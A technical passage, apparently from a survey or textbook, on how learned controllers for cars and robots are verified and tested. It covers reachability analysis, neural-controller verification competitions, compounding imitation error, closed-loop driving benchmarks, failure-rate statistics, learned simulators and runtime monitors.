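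The usual approach is to choose a form for the certificate and have a computer search for coefficients that work. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two state variables and 1,820 with twelve, and a polynomial of degree 8 with twelve variables has 125,970. If the search fails, there may still be a certificate of higher degree, or one that isn't a polynomial. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for polynomial barrier certificates, found one for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds, and it holds for unlimited time. For a pair of coupled oscillators it took 338 seconds, and the certificate meets its conditions only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, which strictly leaves a gap in the proof.

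Researchers also train neural networks to serve as certificates, often together with the controller. Training doesn't guarantee that a network meets the conditions for a certificate, so a verifier has to check them at every state. Li and colleagues do this by computing a bound over a box of states and splitting the box wherever the bound is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once.

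Verification can fail even if the candidate V is valid, for two reasons. First, V and its decrease both approach zero near the target, so a bound with any looseness cannot confirm the decrease there. In the tutorial's simplest example, the verifier accepts a tiny increase instead. Second, V may decrease everywhere inside a rounded set but not in the corners of the box around it, so a check of the full box fails. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that if the state is inside the rounded set, V decreases.

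### Working backwards from the crash

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. It finds every state from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe region. Set V₀ = l and repeat

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }.

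Vₖ(x) is the closest the system comes to the unsafe region within k steps of starting at x, if at each step the controller makes the best choice and the disturbance then makes the worst. If Vₖ(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure from x. In continuous time, the step-by-step calculation becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

For the car behind a stopped truck, if l is the gap, the value over a long enough time horizon is the gap minus the stopping distance. The states where this value is positive therefore form the same controlled-invariant set that the braking formula gives. If friction can take any value in a range, the stopping distance is calculated using the lowest one.

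The method has three advantages over the others: it finds the largest possible safe set rather than just any safe set, gives the action to take in each state, and handles non-linear dynamics and limited actuators. Lin and colleagues used it for the taxiing aircraft.

However, V rarely has a formula, so a program usually stores its value at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need 10¹². At eight bytes per point, one copy of V for six variables would fill eight terabytes, and a computer that updated a billion points a second would take 17 minutes for each step backwards. For a drone with twelve state variables, the grid would have 10²⁴ points, and one step would take about 32 million years. Ten points per variable would reduce the drone's grid to 10¹² points, but that grid would be too coarse to locate an obstacle. Even a fine grid only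 approximates V, so a strict proof also needs a bound on the grid's error.

Over-approximating forward needs no grid, so it can handle many more variables, particularly if the dynamics are linear. For the linear part of the same competition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a heated block in which each state variable is the temperature at one point. With 125,000 variables, CORA bounded the peak temperature at the centre in about 20 minutes. Neither of the two participating tools succeeded with a million variables. Linearity helps because a tool can track the one temperature that matters without describing the rest of the set.

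### How far tools get with neural controllers

A dozen variables is already a lot when the loop contains non-linear dynamics or a neural network. ARCH, a yearly workshop on verification, maintains a set of standard problems with neural controllers. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on discrete-time versions of 12 of these problems. CLIPPER handled ten. It certified six of the eight problems whose requirement holds and computed reachable sets for the four whose requirement fails. CORA came next with eight. Two older tools that encode the whole loop as one optimisation problem could accept only four of the 12.

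CLIPPER was also often much faster. For a car with adaptive cruise control, it took half a second to prove that the distance to a braking car ahead stays safe for five seconds, while CORA took a minute. But no tool handled a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) or a docking spacecraft.

The competition itself uses continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, and some of the verdicts differ.

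| Problem | State variables | Discrete time, six tools | Continuous time, four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Five tools prove it safe | All four prove it safe |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 12 | No tool succeeds | CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it |
| Spacecraft obeys its speed limit | 4 | No tool succeeds | No tool succeeds |
| Pendulum comes upright in time | 2 | The requirement fails | Three tools prove it; one finds a failure |
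| Cart reaches its target (two controllers) | 4 | The requirement fails | All four prove it |

Results for the quadrotor depend heavily on the tool and its settings. CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could complete the proof only after the starting ranges of six variables were shrunk to a hundredth of their width.

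Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that rises non-linearly with the distance to the other craft. Dimension can't be the problem, because the spacecraft has only four state variables and its dynamics are linear apart from the neural controller. The margin is also thin. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is already 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that is 2% too wide fails before the spacecraft has moved. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much larger margin.

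Results for the pendulum and the cart differ because the analyses use different models. In the competition's model, the controller reads the state at intervals and holds its action between readings. Three tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement in that model. The fourth, immrax, used a model in which the controller acts continuously, and found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Akinwande and colleagues converted the problems to discrete time with Euler's method, and the pendulum's requirement also fails in their version.

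For the cart, which is attached to a spring, the cause is probably Euler's method. With the paper's half-second steps, it makes the cart's free oscillation triple in size over five seconds, when the size should stay constant. Another version of the cart problem has a stated step of one second, which would take the cart out of its permitted range at the third step. Five tools certified that version, so they presumably used shorter steps than the paper gives.

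These problems are small by current standards. None of the competition's controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Akinwande and colleagues also tested a braking car with an image-based controller and just two state variables, distance and speed. An earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of the two undecided, and CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those 3,868 safe. For some combinations, it didn't need to analyse the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time.

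Designers can train a controller to be easier to verify. In one competition problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle using either of two controllers. One was trained with an ordinary method, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### When the tool cannot decide

If an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, the system may really be able to reach them, or the overlap may contain only extra states that the tool added. In the loop with lost correlation, suppose the unsafe states begin at 2. After two steps, the tool's range extends to 2.25 and overlaps them, although the true state is within 0.25 of zero and still getting closer. Reporting danger here would be wrong, so the tool reports that the result is inconclusive.

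That verdict depends at least as much on how loose the method's bounds are as on whether the loop is safe. JuliaReach was inconclusive on the quadrotor, but CORA proved the same requirement for the same model and starting states. On a double pendulum, CORA was inconclusive, while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both found a proof. A tool may also run out of time.

Only an actual trajectory that fails can show that a system is unsafe. CORA therefore begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the requirement, the tool encloses that run in a reachable set to rule out numerical error as the cause. If no run fails and the result is inconclusive, the system has not been proved safe or unsafe. An engineer can then try a tighter method, split the starting set or reduce what the proof has to cover.

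### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof in this section assumes that the model, with its bounds on disturbances, covers everything the real system can do. In Geretti and colleagues' traffic problem, three tools proved that a car following a planned path on a public road would not hit anything. The model lets the steering, acceleration and measurements vary within stated limits. Position measurements, for example, may be off by at most 0.002, which is 2 millimetres if the unit is the metre. The equations leave out friction and assume that the car moves exactly where its wheels point, even on a slippery road.

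The three proofs do not all cover the same disturbances. The problem allows disturbances to change at any moment, but JuliaReach cannot represent such changes, so it treated each disturbance as an unknown constant. It was the fastest of the three, at 32 seconds, but its proof would not cover a car whose steering error changes sign halfway round a bend.

An engineer who doubts the bounds can widen them, but the result will be weaker. In the example with the limited actuator, the argument covered any start within 4 of zero when the wind was at most 0.2. If the wind may reach 0.5, it covers only starts within 2.5. If she keeps the bound at 0.2 and the real wind blows steadily at 0.3, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply, and a state that starts at 4 passes 5 on the seventh step.

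## What testing can and cannot show

A test on a real road involves real tyres, weather and other drivers, so unlike a proof, it does not depend on a model. But road tests are slow and can hurt people, so engineers do much of their testing on recorded data and in simulators.

### Why a recording does not predict the loop

The easiest test to run feeds a controller sensor readings recorded while a human drove, and compares each action the controller chooses with the driver's. Engineers call this open-loop evaluation because the controller's actions don't affect what it senses next. If the controller steers slightly too far left, the next recorded image still comes from the middle of the lane.

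On the road, the same error would move the car left of centre, where human drivers rarely are. A controller trained on recordings of human driving is likely to make larger errors there, as TaxiNet does away from the centre line. Those errors move the car even further from the centre, a process called compounding error.

Testing a controller on recorded data measures how often it makes mistakes in recorded states, but not how a mistake affects later steps. Suppose a controller that copies a human driver has an error rate of 0.1% in such a test, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average drive would contain 0.1 mistakes. If instead the first mistake puts the car in a state absent from the recordings, and every action after that is wrong, about 90% of drives still contain no mistake, but the rest contain 51 mistakes on average, so the overall average is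 4.9.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a general bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. If J is the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Here ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10. The bound does not assume that the system can recover from a mistake, and in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

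The bound is much smaller if the engineer measures ε in the states that the learner itself reaches, and if a single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, or 0.3 in the example if u is 3. Ross and colleagues use this in a training method called DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the expert can't recover from a mistake either, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

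Counting mistakes makes sense for a choice between left and right, but a learned steering angle almost never matches the driver's exactly, so the error rate is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the errors instead. They construct problems in which the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. For any method that learns a smooth, deterministic controller from the expert's data alone, the error in operation grows exponentially with the length of the task on at least one of these problems. Ignoring a constant multiplier, the error grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Without the ceiling, this compounds to a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

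This is because the learner does not know the dynamics. Take the plants x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − u(t), with experts that use u = −0.9x and u = 0.9x respectively. Each expert multiplies the state by −0.4 in its own plant, but would multiply it by 1.4 in the other. If every demonstration keeps x at zero, the learner cannot determine which expert it is copying. In this example it could safely do nothing, since the state decays to zero without control in both plants. The proof uses plants with more variables, where a smooth controller that matches the expert in the other directions must also act in the undemonstrated one.

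The theorem concerns the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways to avoid it. Ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations vary enough. The proof does not apply to controllers that commit to several actions at a time, and such controllers did much better in a simulation of the hard case. But if the plant is unstable on its own and the demonstrations are not varied, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth.

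### Driving models that fail to turn

Recent driving models can do much better on an open-loop test than when they have to drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 269 road junctions in three simulators built from real driving recordings. Four of them also had scores from NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop test that judges a four-second plan made from recorded images. Between 86% and 95% of their plans for turns succeeded in NAVSIM. When the same four had to drive the turns in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

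The study also measured how errors grow. Inside a junction, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of images when the model planned from positions on a human's drive, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a similar shift for another driving model, which came much closer to colliding in closed loop than any example in its training data.

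To find out which errors mattered, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered junctions that a model normally passed. This made 18% to 32% of the turns fail, depending on the model, but only when the car was rotated towards one side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 turns that the models had failed. The same corrections in random directions rescued 3. An open-loop test is unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because it always returns the car to a place where a human drove.

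Training the model on states it reached itself, using DAgger, helped a good deal. A lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator passed 51% after further training on recordings, and 76% after DAgger. It also improved in the two simulators where it had not trained. Further training on recovery from deliberate errors had a narrower effect. The model recovered from 23 of 27 injected errors, against 14 for a comparison model, but did no better on ordinary turns in any simulator. So passing a test with artificial errors didn't mean that the model could handle its own errors.

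Some open-loop scores still help to rank models. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which models drive 220 short routes.

| Open-loop score | Models compared | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the planned and human paths | 7 | −0.36 |
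| NAVSIM score for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort | 8 | 0.90 |

For distance error, a correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The seven pairs of scores printed in the paper give about −0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models. The model with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. Distance error also penalises a plan that differs from the human's but is just as good, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

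The NAVSIM score ranked 25 of 28 pairs of models in the same order as the closed-loop test. One exception involved SafeDrive, which had the best score for avoiding collisions but came fifth of eight in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow, overcautious driving. That explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive had a higher progress score than two of the models that beat it, and this version of Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the driving score.

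Open-loop scores can identify very poor models but are less reliable for refining good ones. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest distance error of the five models was also the worst driver in closed loop. In *Lao Siji* (2026), training a driving model for longer on recordings produced the smallest distance error among the variants in its group, but also added the most failures in which the car was at fault.

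### Searching a simulator for failures

In a simulator the controller's actions do affect what it senses next, and nobody gets hurt. Corso and colleagues treat the simulator as a function f that turns a sequence of disturbances x into a trajectory f(x). The engineer also supplies p(x), the probability of each sequence, from data or expert judgement. There are then three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
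- Most-likely failure analysis: find the failing x with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all the failing sequences.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. The car's camera has three independent chances to detect her, and each fails with probability 0.01. On a normal road, the car can stop in time if any of the three succeeds. The road is icy with probability 0.001, and then the car can stop in time only if the first succeeds.

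A falsification search could stop as soon as it found a crash on a normal road after three camera misses, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The most likely failure, a crash on an icy road when the camera misses only the first time, has a probability of 9.8 in a million. Including rarer combinations, the total probability of a crash is 11 in a million.

A real simulator has too many combinations to add up like this, so the engineer has to sample them. With ordinary sampling, one run in 91,000 would fail on average, so estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 9 million runs.

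Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then correcting for it. If the simulator draws ice and each miss with a probability of one half, five runs in sixteen end in a crash. The estimate then weights each crash by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator.

| Type of crash | True probability, per million | Probability in the simulator | Weight, per million |
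|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, only the first chance missed | 9.8 | 1/16 | 157 |
| Normal road, all three missed | 1.0 | 1/16 | 16 |
| Ice, the first and one other missed | 0.2 | 1/8 | 1.6 |
| Ice, all three missed | 0.001 | 1/16 | 0.016 |

Runs without a crash count as zero. The average over all runs is 11 per million, as it should be, and about 1,200 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%.

The method can fail badly if the engineer doesn't know which events are dangerous. Suppose she makes missed detections common but leaves the probability of ice at 0.001. In 1,200 runs, there is a 55% chance that no run has both ice and a missed first detection. Her estimate would then be about 1 in a million, with an apparent error of only 8%, but the true figure is eleven times higher. More runs would eventually expose the mistake, but she couldn't tell from the results that she needed them.

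Falsification, the search for disturbances that make a system fail, has the same weakness. Search algorithms often score each run by how close it came to failing, for example by the smallest distance between two cars, and look for disturbances that lower the score. If the search finds a failure, the engineer knows that the simulated system can fail. Corso and colleagues note that if it finds none, further sampling can raise confidence, but proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

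### Three million hours without a failure

Road tests need no p(x), because the road supplies disturbances at their true frequencies. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect another, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most

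3/n.

Confirming Leahy and colleagues' example requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours would take three million hours of driving without an accident. That would take one car about 340 years of continuous driving, or a thousand cars 250 days if each drove 12 hours a day.

Any accident makes the test longer.

| Accidents during the test | Upper limit on the rate after n hours | Hours needed to confirm one per million |
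|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

A system that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of running for three million hours without an accident. A system with a tenth of that accident rate still has a 26% chance of at least one accident in that time, so a good system may well need the longer test.

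The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the company with a thousand cars updates its software every 30 days, each version drives 360,000 hours. If a version has no accidents in that time, the result supports an upper limit of one accident per 120,000 hours, which is about eight times too high. The company could add up the hours from all its versions if it knew that no update made the car worse, but that is part of what the test should establish. A change can improve one score and still add failures, as the training change in *Lao Siji* did.

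A change of environment can weaken the evidence from testing just as much. Suppose heavy rain made up 1% of the three million hours. The car then has only 30,000 accident-free hours in heavy rain, which supports an upper bound of one accident per 10,000 hours in those conditions. If all its accidents happen in heavy rain and it moves to a city with heavy rain 20% of the time, the old record is consistent with a rate as high as one accident per 50,000 hours, twenty times the required maximum.

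Robotaxis have covered comparable distances. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel, which is five million hours at an average of 20 mph. The total has grown since. But this does not show that the cars meet Leahy and colleagues' requirement, which is for daylight driving on major highways, because most of the miles were on city streets and many were at night. The cars also used many versions of the software, and they have had collisions, including the one in Santa Monica. The mileage is enough to estimate the rate of common crashes fairly precisely, but not the rate of deaths. Human driving in the US results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a single software version does no worse would take about 250 million miles without a death.

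### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can produce three million hours of driving far faster than real driving can, but the 3/n limit on the failure rate then applies only to the simulated car. For example, if the simulated tyres always grip, no number of runs will reveal a skid.

The three simulators that Gao and colleagues used often disagree about which models can turn.

| Driver | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
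|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68% | 9% | 33% |
| UniAD | 57% | 4% | 9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42% | 66% | 28% |
| garage | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| Recorded human drive | 88% | 100% | 89% |

Differences between the simulators' junctions may explain part of this. But models that developers had trained or tested on one of the simulators passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two, so some of the measured skill was specific to that simulator.

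Some simulated failures could not happen on a real road, because many simulators replay recorded traffic that does not respond to the car under test. *Lao Siji* describes a car that stopped where the human driver had stopped but moved off slightly late. A replayed car hit it from behind, though a real driver would probably have waited.

Newer simulators learn from video. Given the current camera images and an action, a neural network generates the next images, and the controller responds to those. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such a simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of two-armed robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of a controller accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared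 from nowhere.

Later simulators run for longer. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight controllers in 30-second runs and found a correlation of 0.989 between their simulated scores and their scores on a real-world leaderboard. The simulator's network builds each image from its earlier ones, so its errors can compound as a controller's do, and Jeon and colleagues had to train it specially to limit this. They also gave controllers credit for partial progress, in case an object vanished halfway through a task. Counting only complete successes lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.922.

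In other comparisons, *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983. The higher figure comes from a simulator that replayed the actions each controller had taken in a real trial. The controllers never saw the generated images, so this was an open-loop test of the simulator.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates shows that a simulator can rank controllers, but not that its rates are right. A simulator that reported half the true rate for every controller would still have a perfect correlation. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an earlier type of simulator often showed a robot completing a grasp that had actually failed. A line fitted to that simulator's results would predict a success rate of about 9% for a controller that always fails. The improved version cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage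 points, measured against a conventional physics simulator. Individual trials are even harder to predict. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best simulator correctly predicted the success or failure of 74% of attempts.

Errors of this size matter little for choosing between a controller that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time, but they make the simulators useless for confirming a failure rate of one in a million. Even DreamTrue's average bias of only 0.42 percentage points corresponds to 4,200 failures in a million.

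All these figures are for robot arms. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists similar simulators for cars, including one that generates only the camera images and leaves traffic and physics to conventional software. It also warns that a simulator's agreement with reality depends on the controllers used to check it. The simulator's errors can compound as a learner's do, because a new controller may reach states that the simulator has never modelled, or do well by exploiting one of its errors.

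Learned simulators are more useful for falsification, because an engineer can check each failure they produce. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images of ordinary scenes and watched what the controller did. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

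### Watching the system while it runs

If testing can't cover every situation, a monitor could watch the system in operation and intervene when something seems wrong. Some monitors check whether the sensor data resemble the training data, and others check whether the system is still within its operational design domain.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a system that continuously estimates how likely a self-parking car's object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. The system combines live measurements of conditions such as light, fog and speed with what the engineers know about the detector.

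A monitor's reliability depends on how well it defines normal conditions. In this design, an algorithm can refine the limits of the domain using simulated runs. Read as a decision tree, one set of example rules puts the car outside its domain between about 44 and 57 km/h, but inside it at lower and higher speeds. This has no obvious physical reason, so the algorithm has probably learned a coincidence in the simulated data. Some dangers also don't show up in the monitor's readings, such as the girl in Santa Monica before she came into view.

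False alarms limit how strongly a monitor can react. Suppose a monitor checks a car once a second, raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, and catches 99% of real dangers, which occur once in 10,000 hours. It makes 36 million checks in 10,000 hours, so there are about 360 false alarms for every real danger. If the car brakes hard at each alarm, and one unnecessary stop in 360 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes about as many accidents as it prevents.

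Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that an uncertainty score has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. When a car's prediction of where another vehicle is going becomes more uncertain, the car can slow down, leave more room or carry on. The same score can be useful with one response and harmful with another.

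A correct alarm doesn't guarantee that a safe response exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second on packed snow, and its monitor detects the low friction only when the brakes come on, 25 metres from a stopped truck. The alarm is correct but comes too late to prevent the crash. Handing control to a person also takes time. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, the car travels 45 metres first. A car can usually stop somewhere, though stopping on a level crossing is dangerous, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

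The response is also a controller. It takes over in unusual states, where test data are scarcest, and switching to it creates a new loop that someone has to analyse.

Monitoring works best when engineers have proved that the response is safe from a known set of states. The monitor then only has to trigger the response before the system leaves that set. For the car behind the truck, the response is full braking, and the monitor must apply it before the gap shrinks to the braking distance, with some allowance for delay. This protects the car from the truck even if nobody can verify the neural network that normally drives the car. But the monitor still needs a value for the friction to calculate the braking distance.
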